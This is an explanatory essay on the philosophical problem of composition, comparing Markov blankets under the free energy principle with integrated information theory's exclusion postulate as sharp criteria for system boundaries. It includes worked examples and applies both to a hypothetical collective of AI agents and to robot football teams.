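# Markov Blankets and Maximal Integrated Information as Boundaries of Unified Systems, Including Groups of AI Agents

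## Why a rule for when parts form a whole is expected to be sharp

Markov blankets and maxima of integrated information are two scientific proposals about where one system ends and the next begins. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, such a blanket separates a cell, a brain or an animal from its surroundings, and a larger system's blanket can contain those of many smaller ones. Integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, identifies a conscious system by its integrated information, which measures how far its causal powers exceed those of its parts. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information counts as a system, a rule called the exclusion postulate.

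Both proposals bear on the question of when several things make up one further thing, which philosophers usually discuss using examples such as bricks and hammers. This relation is called composition, and the study of parts and wholes is called mereology. Many philosophers expect any rule for composition to be sharp, with a yes or no answer for every collection of things, because of an argument about vagueness by David Lewis and Theodore Sider. The argument also makes an exact scientific quantity look attractive as the basis for a rule, since everyday ideas such as closeness and cohesion are not exact.

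### The composition question

Van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, asked what someone would have to do to get a set of non-overlapping material objects to compose something. The person may be omnipotent, so the objects can be quarks or stars as well as bricks. Things compose an object when each of them is part of it, no two of them share a part, and every part of the object shares a part with at least one of them. By this definition, the bricks of a house compose the house, and so do its north and south halves, and so do its atoms.

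A rule stating when parts compose a whole would not explain what composition is. Van Inwagen compares it to the rule that a number has a reciprocal if it is not zero, which is true and useful but does not tell a beginner what a reciprocal is.

Van Inwagen argues that things can touch, or even be firmly attached, without composing anything. Two people who shake hands touch, just as the wooden blocks in a child's model cathedral do, but he thinks it plain that no new two-person object comes into being. If their fingers suddenly locked in paralysis, so that nobody could pull them apart, there would still be no extra object. He reaches the same conclusion when people are glued together and when a mad surgeon joins twin sisters at the wrist. Requiring contact also excludes things that should count as wholes. McQueen and Tsuchiya (2023) point out in *When do parts form wholes?* that the oxygen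 atom in a water molecule sits about 96 picometres from each hydrogen atom, so on a strict reading the atoms do not touch and there is no molecule.

There are three general positions on when parts form a whole. Nihilism is the view that two or more things never compose anything, so only simples (things without parts) exist. Universalism is the view that any collection of non-overlapping things composes a further object. Restricted composition is the view that only some collections do.

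McQueen and Tsuchiya illustrate the difference with a toy world of two simples. A nihilist counts two things in it, while a universalist counts three, because the simples compose a further object however far apart they are. On restricted composition the count is two or three, depending on whether the simples meet the condition for composing an object. If the same simples never compose two objects at once, a world of *n* simples contains *n* things for the nihilist and 2ⁿ − 1 for the universalist, so ten simples give counts of 10 and 1,023.

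Restricted composition is the common-sense view, and its rivals have strange results. Nihilists hold that there are no tables or dogs, only simples arranged like tables and dogs. Universalists have to accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) calls trout-turkeys, single objects made up of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. Philosophers tolerate these results largely because of the argument from vagueness.

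### The argument from vagueness

Lewis gave the argument in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), and Sider rebuilt it in *Four-Dimensionalism* (2001). A believer in restricted composition will think that a hammer's head and handle compose nothing when they are at opposite ends of a room, but compose a hammer when the head is firmly on the handle. A film of the assembly could show the head moving only a tiny distance from each frame to the next. On this view, the head and handle compose nothing in the first frame and compose a hammer in the last. So either there is an exact frame at which composition begins, or there is a run of frames in which it is indeterminate whether the head and handle compose anything.

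It is hard to believe that a new object appears at an exact frame. The only relevant change is that the head is a fraction of a millimetre closer, and it is hard to see how that could explain why the world now contains one more object. In *Symposium on Four-Dimensionalism*, Sider (2004) calls this idea hypersensitivity, meaning that an arbitrarily small shift in the arrangement of matter would make a definite difference to how many things exist. In his 2001 book, he called such a cut-off "metaphysically arbitrary", but granted that everyone must accept some brute facts and that it is hard to say why one is worse than another.

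The alternative is a run of borderline frames. This looks harmless, since there are borderline cases of baldness and redness and nobody minds. Sider's reply is that composition affects how many things there are. If the head and handle compose a hammer there are three things, and if they do not there are two, so if it is indeterminate whether they do, then it is indeterminate whether there are two things or three. But Sider (2003), in *Against Vague Existence*, observes that a sentence of pure logic can state a number. The one for two is

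∃x∃y(x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(z = x ∨ z = y)).

This sentence means that there are two different things, x and y, and that everything is one or the other. Other versions add a predicate for concrete things, so that numbers and sets are not counted. If the sentence can be indeterminate, then at least one of the expressions "there is", "everything", "and", "or" and "is identical with" must be vague. Sider thinks that none of them is.

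That claim rests on Lewis's theory that vagueness is indecision about what words mean. In the Australian outback, there are many regions with slightly different precise edges, rather than one object with blurred edges, and nobody has chosen one of them as the meaning of "the outback". Similarly, one candidate meaning of "bald" draws the line at a hundred hairs, another at a hundred and one, and so on. This account does not extend to "there is", for a reason Castillo-Gamboa reconstructs in *The Argument from Determinate Vagueness*. Two candidate meanings of "there is" would have to differ over some object, which one covers and the other leaves out. But then there is something that the narrower meaning leaves out, so it is restricted, as when a host says "there is beer" and means beer in the fridge, and it cannot be a candidate for the unrestricted meaning.

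If composition starts at no exact frame and no frame is a borderline case, then it doesn't change from one end of the film to the other. So composition either always happens or never does. The argument does not settle which, but Lewis and Sider both chose universalism, the view that it always happens.

The argument for a sharp rule needs cases in which it is indeterminate whether the whole exists. Indeterminacy about which parts it has is not enough, and this matters for any rule about systems with shifting membership. *Composition and Vagueness* (Merricks, 2005) describes a woman, Alice, who slowly loses a single atom. For a while it is indeterminate whether the atom is still part of her, and so whether the full set of atoms composes her. Yet Alice and the atom both definitely exist throughout, so the number of things is never indeterminate.

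Lewis argued that people believe in restricted composition because they are happy with wholes whose parts stand out from their surroundings, stick together and act jointly, but not with scattered ones. These conditions are all vague, so a restriction that followed them would be vague too, which he held to be impossible. A precise restriction would be possible, but it would not match the conditions that made people want it. He concluded that "no restriction on composition can serve the intuitions that motivate it".

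### Five tests for a precise rule

Many defenders of restricted composition respond by accepting that existence can be vague. Van Inwagen did so in 1990, when he proposed that things compose something only when their activities constitute a life, which he admitted is a matter of degree. Castillo-Gamboa calls this the most popular reply and argues that it fails against a revised version of the argument. Defenders who reject vague existence have to accept a sharp cut-off and explain it, perhaps with a scientific quantity.

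In *Vagueness, Multiplicity and Parts*, Nolan (2004) shows how a precise rule could satisfy vague intuitions about composition. Imagine that custom requires a dictator to exempt one bald citizen from tax each year. "Bald" is vague, but if the dictator names a man without a single hair, his choice is precise and meets the condition. Composition could work the same way. Suppose that intuition supplies only clear cases: things that touch, resist separation and act together compose something, and widely scattered things that move independently do not. A precise rule can respect both and draw its line somewhere between them. Lewis's dilemma would return only if intuition dictated a verdict for every case in vague terms, and it is doubtful that anyone's intuitions are so complete.

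That shows that a sharp rule could fit, but not what would make its cut-off a good one. Merricks imagines that all composite objects, and no simples, emit a loud whistle, that the whistle does not reduce to anything their parts do, and that it is never vague whether a thing is whistling. Anyone going through the series of cases could then hear exactly where composition starts, and the cut-off would no longer seem incredible. Merricks adds that a smooth series makes a sharp cut-off implausible only when the series varies the factors that determine the outcome. In a line of men ordered by their level of DHT, a hormone that contributes to baldness, a plainly bald man may well stand next to one who plainly is not. Similarly, small changes in distance might accompany a sudden change in whatever determines composition.

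Merricks proposes that what marks a whole is causal power beyond anything its parts do together, and McQueen and Tsuchiya propose integrated information for a similar role. A quantity has to pass five tests to mark sharply when parts form a whole.

1. It is exact. Every collection of parts has a definite value, and that value falls definitely on one side of the line. "Close enough" fails, and so does "alive" if life is a matter of degree.

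2. Its cut-off is not arbitrary. Nolan's example of an arbitrary rule is that atoms compose something when they are no more than 1.34 millimetres apart. Why not 1.36? Nolan replies for the metaphysician, who need only hold that there is some cut-off and can leave its place unknown. A scientist who offers a formula has named the place and cannot use that defence. A line between zero and more than zero, or at the point where a quantity peaks, is easier to defend, because nobody has to pick a number.

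3. It does not depend on the modeller's choices. If two scientists can describe the same matter with different variables or time steps and find different boundaries, both boundaries may be perfectly exact, but so is each of the many regions that "the outback" might mean. Someone still has to choose between them, and what exists should not turn on that choice.

4. It returns one verdict per case. An exact quantity can still produce a tie or have no defined value for some systems. Near-duplicates are a particular danger. Merricks asks about all the atoms of a person except one in the left arm. Whatever score the whole person gets, that collection will probably get almost the same, and if both count as conscious beings there are two people in one chair.

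5. It sorts cases acceptably. After Nolan's point this can only mean getting the clear cases right, since any sharp line will surprise somebody in the middle. There is room for argument about how many clear cases a good theory may overrule. Van Inwagen's answer in terms of life does away with tables, and some philosophers can live with that.

Universalism and nihilism meet every requirement except sorting cases acceptably into wholes and non-wholes, and they do so without any science. A rule based on a quantity such as integrated information must sort cases better while still meeting the other requirements. This is hard, though a philosopher who accepts that existence can be vague can relax the requirement of exactness.

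### A group of AI agents

Intuition about when parts form a whole is fairly reliable for people shaking hands but poor for software. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps and takes actions along the way. Suppose three worker agents and a coordinator communicate only through a shared message board. The coordinator posts assignments on the board, and the workers read them and post their results there. A single interface carries a user's requests to the board and answers back. This is a small AI collective, meaning several AI agents that exchange messages or share memory while working, considered as a possible single system. There are 26 ways to combine two or more of the five parts (the four agents and the board), including the whole group, the coordinator with the board, and two workers without the board to connect them. A universalist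 holds that all 26 combinations are further objects, and a nihilist holds that none are. Anyone in between needs a reason to count some combinations and not others.

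## The case for Markov blankets as the boundaries of real systems

Defenders of restricted composition could try to identify a whole by how its members connect to each other and to the outside world. Markov blankets describe these connections exactly. They were first used to simplify calculations, and Friston and his colleagues later turned the idea into a claim about cells, brains and anything else that lasts.

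### Pearl's blanket

Two variables are independent when the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when this holds for anyone who already knows the third. Umbrella sales and traffic jams rise and fall together because rain causes both. But if rain is the only link, someone who knows how hard it is raining learns nothing more about the traffic from the umbrella sales. With μ for the inside of a system, η for the outside and b for whatever lies between them, the condition is

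p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

For any fixed value of b, the probability that an inside value and an outside value occur together is the product of their separate probabilities.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that directly influence it), its children (the variables it directly influences) and the other parents of its children. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with seven variables. Variable 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7, and variable 4 is another parent of one of those children. So the blanket of variable 5 is {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}, and anyone who knows those five values learns nothing more about variable 5 from variable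 1.

The blanket includes the other parents of the children because two unrelated causes become linked for anyone who has seen their common effect. For example, if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

A Markov blanket understood as a property of a statistical model is called a Pearl blanket. Every set of variables in a network has one, although in a densely connected network it may include all the remaining variables. Having a Pearl blanket therefore can't distinguish collections that are wholes from those that aren't.

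### A worked example

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, use three variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to several variables. In the version below, the signs are different from theirs, so that neighbouring variables rise and fall together. Each variable has an average of zero, and this is their precision matrix:

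| | Inside μ | Blanket b | Outside η |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside μ** | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Blanket b** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Outside η** | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of variables varies together. For Gaussian variables, a zero in the precision matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others. The two zeros in the corners therefore represent the blanket condition.

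The inside and the outside are still correlated. Inverting the matrix gives the covariance matrix, with rows (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.75). The covariance of inside and outside is 0.25 and each has a variance of 0.75, so their correlation is 0.25 / 0.75, or 1/3. Someone who sees only the inside can therefore guess the outside better than chance.

When the blanket is fixed at a value b, the expected values of the inside and the outside are both b/2. If b = 2, for example, both are 1. The covariance that remains between them is 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.5)/1 = 0, so the blanket accounts for all of their correlation.

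This is a promising basis for a sharp rule, because each entry in the matrix is either zero or nonzero, and zero is not an arbitrary cut-off. (Whether real systems ever contain exact zeros is a separate question.) But a cell is more than three numbers with a fixed distribution, because it acts on its surroundings and stays recognisable for a long time.

### The free energy principle

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, added both features. First, he divided the blanket into sensory states and active states, where a state is the value of some variable, such as the concentration of an ion. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states, which influence active states, which in turn influence external states. Internal states do not act back on sensory states, and external states do not act directly on active states. In a bacterium, the sensory states could be those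 of the membrane, and the active states could be those of the protein filaments beneath it that change its shape.

Second, Friston required the system to have a steady state. The system keeps changing, partly because of random fluctuations, but over a long period the probability of finding it in any given condition stays the same. For living things this is a non-equilibrium steady state, which lasts only while energy flows through the system. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compares this steady state to an organism's phenotype, the recognisable pattern it maintains over its life.

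The free energy principle is the claim that a system with a blanket and a steady state behaves as if it were inferring the causes of what reaches it. The argument begins with how such a system moves. In the simplest case, its average motion is

f(x) = (Γ + Q) ∇ log p(x),

where x stands for all the states together and p(x) is their steady-state probability. The term ∇ log p(x) points towards more probable states, like an arrow pointing uphill. Γ depends on the strength of the random fluctuations and sends the system up the hill, while Q sends it around the hill at a constant height. Friston compares the combined motion to a walk up a winding mountain path. Without this climb, the fluctuations would scatter the system and it would lose its characteristic form.

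In a system with a Markov blanket, external states do not act directly on internal or active states. The same kind of equation therefore holds for internal and active states alone, using only the probabilities of internal and blanket states. So the inside of a cell tends to return to its usual condition even though nothing in it responds directly to the outside.

The last step is to describe this motion as inference. Since inside and outside are both correlated with the blanket, one can pair each internal state with a probability distribution over external states. In the Gaussian example, the natural choice is to pair an inside value μ with a bell curve for the outside, centred on μ with variance 1/2. When b = 2, the inside is 1 on average, and the curve paired with 1 is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the outside when b = 2. The average internal state therefore encodes the correct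 distribution over external states, even though inside and outside never interact directly.

Variational free energy measures how far a particular internal state falls short of this. With q for the distribution paired with μ, it is

F(b, μ) = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − log p(b, μ).

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The other term is surprisal, which is large when the combination of blanket and internal states is improbable. In the example, F equals 2(μ − b/2)² + b²/2 plus a constant. For any b, F is lowest at μ = b/2, which is also the average inside value. Systems at a steady state tend to return after a disturbance to probable conditions, which have low free energy, so the return looks like the correction of a mistaken belief.

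Da Costa and colleagues show that the pairing is possible only when the inside has enough variety. If two blanket states have the same average effect on the inside, they must also go with the same average outside. Even when the pairing is possible, the physics does not require it. The engineer Bert de Vries, who works with the principle, says the interpretation is "not forced by the dynamics themselves" and that the choice of distribution is not unique.

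This matters less for boundaries than it may seem, because someone who doubts that bacteria perform inference can reject the last step and still accept the blanket. The more serious limitation is that the principle assumes a blanket. Millidge and colleagues describe this assumption as a stipulation about which systems the theory covers. The mathematics applies if a system has a blanket and a steady state, so the reason to think that real things have blankets must come from somewhere else.

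### Why anything that lasts would need a blanket

In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) begins by asking how something can be distinguished from everything else. He answers that a thing must have internal states that are statistically separable from the states that do not belong to it. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) argue for this by comparing three arrangements.

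A system that is distinct from its surroundings but open to them needs a third set of states, the Markov blanket, that both limits and carries the contact between the two. If every state in a region acted directly on every other, no state would have a distinctive pattern of connections, and nothing would determine which states belong to a cell and which to its surroundings. Two sets of states that never interact are separate, but an organism can't be cut off from its surroundings in this way because it needs to exchange matter and energy with them. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) also describes the blanket as both separating a thing from its environment and coupling the two.

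The argument is stronger because a cell can't persist without its blanket. Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that if the blanket deteriorates, nothing distinguishes the cell from the surrounding molecules, and it ceases to exist. On this view, the cell's own activity has to maintain the blanket, so the blanket isn't a line that biologists draw for convenience. A Markov blanket understood as a real boundary between a physical system and its surroundings is called a Friston blanket.

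In 2013 Friston also gave a physical reason to expect blankets to be common. Many forces act only over short distances, so distant things can influence each other only through what lies between them, and the things in between will form a blanket. He concluded that blankets are almost inevitable in such a world. But he argued that a candle flame has no blanket, because the flow of gas from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions between molecules almost at once. Many people would call a flame a thing, so the criterion conflicts with common sense in at least one case.

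The argument makes a strong case that a lasting, open system must have limited contact with its surroundings. It makes a weaker case for conditional independence in particular, because conditional independence can hold even when contact is not limited. Da Costa and colleagues took a system of three Gaussian variables and added a circulating motion in which the inside and the outside influence each other directly. The steady-state probabilities did not change, so at every moment the inside and outside were still independent given the blanket, but a blanket that allows such direct influence is a weak boundary.

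The theory has changed in response. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (Da Costa, 2023) says that the proper definition applies to paths instead of momentary states. Given the whole history of the blanket over some period, the history of the inside must be independent of the history of the outside. According to the sparse coupling conjecture, a blanket over paths also guarantees a blanket at each moment if the system is complex enough, but so far there are only partial proofs. The newer definition is closer to what a biologist would mean by a boundary.

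This argument also falls short of a rule for composition, because even if everything that lasts has a blanket, it doesn't follow that everything with a blanket is a thing. *Parcels and particles* (Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2020) closes this gap by definition, using the blanket to say what counts as a particle, its general word for a thing. The resulting category is very broad. Kirchhoff and colleagues consider two pendulum clocks that fall into step because they hang from the same movable beam, and treat the beam as a Markov blanket between them. They accept that each pendulum performs "mere active inference" on the other, and reserve "autonomous" for systems that can select actions by their expected consequences. Breadth is less of a problem for a theory of things than for a theory of minds, since a pendulum is at least a thing. Critics' deeper worry is that Friston has mistaken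 a feature of models for a feature of the world.

### Blankets within blankets

If cells and animals are both real systems, both need blankets, and an animal's blanket must enclose those of its cells. Friston illustrates this nesting by zooming in on a planet. From far away, the states of the planet's surface are enough to describe how it takes part in the solar system. Closer up, there is a city of commuters. Each commuter has a blanket with a brain behind it, and the brain's cells and the organelles inside them have blankets too. Friston calls this "Markov blankets all the way down" and holds that no scale is privileged except the one that matters for the thing in question.

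Ordinary composition works similarly, since bricks make up walls and walls make up a house. Nested blankets therefore do not conflict with each other, and they provide a separate answer to the composition question at each level.

*Parcels and particles* describes a procedure for moving up a level. The procedure starts with a set of states and the strengths of the influences between them, and groups the states into particles, each with its own blanket. It then discards the internal states, because they affect other particles only through the blankets. Next, it combines each particle's blanket states into patterns that rise and decay together, and keeps only the patterns that decay slowly. After one second, a pattern with a decay rate of 10 per second has almost vanished, while one with a rate of 0.1 per second still has about 90% of its strength. The slow patterns become the states of the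 next level, where the procedure repeats. By construction, each level describes larger and slower things than the one before.

Friston and colleagues had hoped the recipe would give neuroscientists a practical way to divide up brain scans. They dropped this aim because the theoretical foundations, including whether the division is unique, proved too complicated. Leaving uniqueness open matters for a theory of real boundaries, because if the same influences between states allow two different groupings, we would need something other than the influences to choose between them.

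Under this recipe, purposeful activity at one scale becomes fast random fluctuation at the next scale up, as *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018) explains. For example, a commuter running for a train has a goal, but the run is noise in a description of the whole city.

Kirchhoff and colleagues extend the nesting from organelles to cells, organs, organisms and social systems. They think a group of blankets has a larger blanket only if the slow behaviour of the whole feeds back on its members and constrains them, so that the whole maintains itself. They also think the boundary can extend beyond the skin. The water boatman is an insect that breathes underwater from air bubbles trapped in the hairs of its abdomen. It couldn't maintain itself for long underwater without the bubbles, so Kirchhoff and colleagues count them as part of its blanket.

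Palacios and colleagues ran simulations to show that larger blankets actually form, which the earlier work had not shown. The first simulation had 16 identical cells that could move around and release chemical signals, which faded with distance. Any cell could become an internal, active or sensory member of the group. Each started with built-in expectations about which signals each type should receive. For example, internal cells should receive signals from internal and active cells but not from sensory ones. The cells moved and adjusted their signals until their expectations matched what they received, and they ended up with an internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the surface.

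The second simulation added a level, with 16 groups of 16 cells. To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated one group in full and represented the other 15 by their average behaviour. Each cell now had to settle both its role within its group and its group's role within the larger whole. The local roles emerged quickly. The cells took longer to converge on the group's role, but eventually all 16 identified their group as active.

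These results show little more than that nesting is possible. The cells began with expectations that only a blanket could satisfy. Palacios and colleagues attribute those expectations to evolution, and they say that not every collection of interacting systems would organize itself this way. The cells reached the same arrangement from different starting positions, but small changes in how mobile they were or how quickly the signals faded altered it. There was also no environment beyond the cells, so the outer layer had nothing to shield the inner cells from.

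Still, Palacios and colleagues conclude that a multicellular organism differs from a culture of cells in a dish in that a blanket emerges around the organism's cells as a group. Many defenders of restricted composition would want to draw this distinction, and this account gives a reason for it.

### When several agents count as one

De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the most explicit conditions under which a group of agents can itself be described as an agent. Each member already has its own blanket and steady state. De Vries wants engineers to be able to build large intelligent systems by combining smaller ones, all of which work by minimising free energy.

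The first task is to sort the variables. De Vries divides each agent's sensory, active and external states into those that face outwards, towards the world beyond the group, and those that face inwards, towards other members. His running example is robot football, and a team whose robots communicate by radio might divide up like this:

| Variables of each agent | In a robot football team | Role in the collective |
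|---|---|---|
| Outward-facing sensory states | Camera images of the ball and opponents | Blanket |
| Outward-facing active states | Running and kicking | Blanket |
| Internal states | The robot's estimates and plans | Inside |
| Inward-facing sensory states | Messages received from teammates | Inside |
| Inward-facing active states | Messages sent to teammates | Inside |
| External states that link members | The radio channel | Inside |
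| Other external states | The ball, the pitch and the opponents | Outside |

An agent has sensory, active, internal and external states, written s, a, μ and η. The collective blanket is the set of all sᵒᵘᵗ and aᵒᵘᵗ. The collective inside is the set of all μ, sⁱⁿ, aⁱⁿ and ηⁱⁿ, and the outside is the set of all ηᵒᵘᵗ. So most of what separates one robot from another is inside the team. The radio channel is outside every robot but inside the team, so the whole consists of the robots and whatever connects them.

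De Vries then states three conditions.

1. **Coupling only through blankets.** Members influence each other through their blanket states and the environment they share, never through a direct link between their internal states. One robot's plans affect the message it sends, the message travels over the radio channel, a teammate's receiver picks it up, and only then do the teammate's plans change.

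2. **Separation of timescales.** Each member's own inference runs faster than the interaction between members. A robot might update its estimate of the ball's position many times between two messages. The quick fluctuations inside each member can then be replaced by averages, leaving slow collective variables such as the team's formation.

3. **A collective steady state.** There is a stable long-run probability distribution over the collective's internal, sensory, active and external states. It is not enough for each member to have a steady state of its own. The coupled system as a whole must keep returning to a characteristic range of conditions.

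When all three hold, the equation for an individual's motion also applies to the group. The group's internal and active states tend towards more probable conditions, which can also be interpreted as inference. The members remain agents when the group becomes an agent.

De Vries intends the first condition to guarantee the collective blanket, but the blanket also depends on what else can affect the shared environment. If a spectator's phone interferes with the radio channel, the interference affects the inside of the team without passing through any robot's camera. The team's blanket is then incomplete, even though each robot's own blanket is intact.

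The conditions are based on earlier theoretical work by Friston and others, and de Vries does not test them on a working system. He presents them as sufficient for describing a group as one agent, so a group that fails to meet one of them might still be a single system in some other way.

The second condition is the hardest to reconcile with a sharp rule. A direct link between two robots' internal states is either present or absent, but "faster" comes in degrees, and de Vries does not say how much faster each member's inference must be. Suppose the robots exchange messages once a minute, then slightly more often, and so on until messages arrive as quickly as each robot can update its own estimates. The condition holds at the start and fails at the end, with no obvious point where it stops holding. The film of the hammer raises the same problem, with the distance between the head and the handle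 in place of the rate of messages.

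## The case for maximal integrated information as the boundary of a system

Integrated information theory avoids the problem with de Vries's timescales because it has no threshold to set. The boundary falls around whichever of the overlapping candidates has the most integrated information.

IIT is a theory of consciousness, so its account of boundaries starts from experience rather than from what holds a cell or an animal together. Tononi and his colleagues first identify the properties that every experience has, then work out what a physical system would need to be like to account for them.

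### From experience to physical postulates

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from the existence of experience, which nobody can coherently doubt, since doubting is itself an experience. They add five axioms, which are properties they take to be true of every conceivable experience. Each axiom has a matching postulate, a property that a physical system must have to support an experience.

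| Axiom | In experience | Postulate for the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | Its units can affect something and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for whoever has it | The system affects itself and is affected by itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | Its present state picks out a specific cause and a specific effect |
| Integration | It is one whole, with the left side not felt separately from the right | The whole picks these out in a way that separate parts could not |
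| Exclusion | It contains what it contains, neither less nor more | A definite set of units does this |
| Composition | It has structure, such as a body lying on a bed | Subsets of the units have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

The translation relies on the idea that to exist physically is to have causal power. Albantakis and colleagues trace this idea to Plato's *Sophist*, where anything that can act or be acted on is real, but they require that a thing can do both. So a unit that only sends signals to the rest of a system, or only receives them, can't be part of it.

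Tononi treats the step from the axioms to the postulates as an inference to the best explanation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains. The axioms do not entail the postulates, since someone could accept that experience exists and still deny that it has any effects, as epiphenomenalists do. The support for the postulates therefore depends on how good an explanation they provide.

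The boundary depends on the exclusion axiom. Albantakis and colleagues describe someone who wakes and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience includes the whole scene in front of them, not just the left half, and it doesn't include the wall behind their head. They argue that if an experience has a definite extent, the units that support it must be a definite set too. In an earlier formulation of the axiom, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) wrote in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* that every experience has unique borders and a particular grain in space and time.

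Exclusion is also the least secure of the axioms. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, read it as the claim that when an experience exists, no other experience with more or less content exists alongside it. They call this a reasonable assumption but say that, unlike the other axioms, it isn't obvious from introspection. That seems right, because a person can notice that their visual field has an edge, but not whether some part of their brain also supports a smaller experience of the left half alone, since that experience would not be theirs. Introspection supports the claim that each experience has a border, but IIT needs a further principle to settle how many experiences one brain contains.

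### Two units that form a whole

McQueen and Tsuchiya illustrate integration using IIT 2.0, an older version whose measure can be calculated by hand. Their system AB has two units, each of which is on (1) or off (0), and the units swap values at every time step. Suppose A is on and B is off. The pair has four possible states, but only the state with A off and B on could have come just before, and only that state can come next. Narrowing four possibilities to one gives log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits of information.

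We then subtract the information each part specifies on its own. A's next value depends entirely on B, so if random noise replaces the signal from B, A's present value gives no information about its next one. The same is true of B. The pair's integrated information is therefore 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

If an identical pair, CD, is placed next to AB with no connection between them, the four units have 16 possible states. The present state again narrows these down to one, which gives 4 bits of information. But AB accounts for 2 of those bits and CD for the other 2, so the integrated information of ABCD is 4 − (2 + 2) = 0. AB and CD are therefore two separate wholes that do not form a third together.

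The photodiodes in a digital camera's sensor, for example, record light without affecting each other, so they don't form a single system, even though the image is informative to someone who looks at it.

The amount of integrated information depends on the version of the theory. McQueen and Tsuchiya report that AB has one unit under IIT 3.0 instead of two. IIT 4.0 uses a more elaborate measure, partly because real systems are noisy and their connections often run in only one direction.

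### Scoring a candidate in IIT 4.0

*IIT Wiki Version 1.0* (Hendren, 2024) divides the procedure into six steps, the first five to find the boundary and the last to describe the experience inside it.

Applying IIT requires a causal model that lists the units, their possible states, and the probability of each next state given each present one. These probabilities come from interventions, in which an experimenter puts the units into every possible state and records what follows. Umbrella sales and traffic jams rise and fall together, but forcing people to buy umbrellas would not slow the traffic, so this model would contain no link between them. IIT gives every state equal weight, including states that the system almost never reaches, whereas the free energy principle starts from how often a system visits each state.

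Any set of units can be a candidate system. The units outside it become background conditions, which can influence the probabilities but add nothing to the candidate's own causal power.

**Find its cause and effect.** Let s be the candidate's present state and e a possible next state. The intrinsic information that s specifies about e is

ii(s, e) = p(e | s) log₂ [p(e | s) / p(e)],

where p(e) is the probability of e averaged over all possible present states. The logarithm measures how much more likely the present state makes e. The factor in front measures how far the system's causal power is concentrated on e instead of being spread over several outcomes. The candidate's effect is the e with the highest value, and a similar formula picks out its cause.

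*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) shows how much noise can reduce a system's intrinsic information. Its example starts with four units that completely determine their next state. With 16 possible states, their intrinsic information is 1 × log₂(1 / (1/16)) = 4. If one unit becomes unreliable and reaches its expected value only 60% of the time, this falls to 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / (1/16)), just under 2. This is why a winning candidate doesn't keep growing, because taking in a unit it has little control over would dilute its causal power.

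**Cut it at its weakest point.** To test whether the candidate is really one system, divide it into parts and replace the connections between them with noise. The loss on the effect side is

φ(cut) = p(e | s) log₂ [p(e | s) / p_cut(e | s)],

where p_cut is the probability after the cut. There is a matching loss on the cause side, and the smaller of the two counts. Cuts can run in one direction only. If B stopped affecting A in the swap system, then severing the link from B to A would change nothing, and the score would be zero. In general, a candidate scores zero unless influence can travel from every unit to every other, directly or through the rest of the candidate.

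The system integrated information, φs, is the loss at the weakest cut. Cutting off one unit severs few connections, so it would often look like the weakest cut if losses were compared directly. Albantakis and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the maximum number of connections that the cut could sever, and choose the cut with the lowest ratio. φs is the undivided loss at that cut.

For AB, cutting the connection in one direction halves the probability of the next state, which is a loss of 1. Cutting the connections in both directions gives a loss of 2. The loss per connection is the same in both cases, and IIT 4.0 breaks such ties by taking the larger loss, so φs = 2. For ABCD, separating the two pairs loses nothing, so φs = 0. IIT 4.0 therefore agrees with the older measure on both examples.

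Most cases are less clear-cut. Marshall and colleagues compare several networks of four noisy units. In one, the connections are spread evenly, with no obvious place to cut, and φs is 48% of the intrinsic information. In another, A and B are strongly connected, as are C and D, but the links between the pairs are weak. The weakest cut separates the pairs, and φs is 0.148, only 21% of the intrinsic information. Such a weak point is called a fault line. The network is still somewhat integrated, so a rule that counted anything with φs above zero as a whole would count these four units as one. But when C and D are treated as background, φs for the pair AB is about 0.24, so the pairs have a better claim to be wholes than the network that contains them.

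### Keeping the highest score

The search for complexes computes integrated information (φs) for every set of units and keeps the set with the highest value as a complex. It then discards every set that shares a unit with that complex and repeats the process on the remaining units until none are left. Three units have seven candidate sets, eight have 255 and twenty have more than a million, so a full search is practical only for small models.

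Albantakis and colleagues work through a network of three units, *a*, B and C (lower case means the unit is off). The pair *a*B has a higher φs (0.17) than *a* alone (0.04) or all three units together (0.13), so *a*B is a complex. The set of three is integrated, but it doesn't count as a system because it overlaps *a*B, whose φs is higher.

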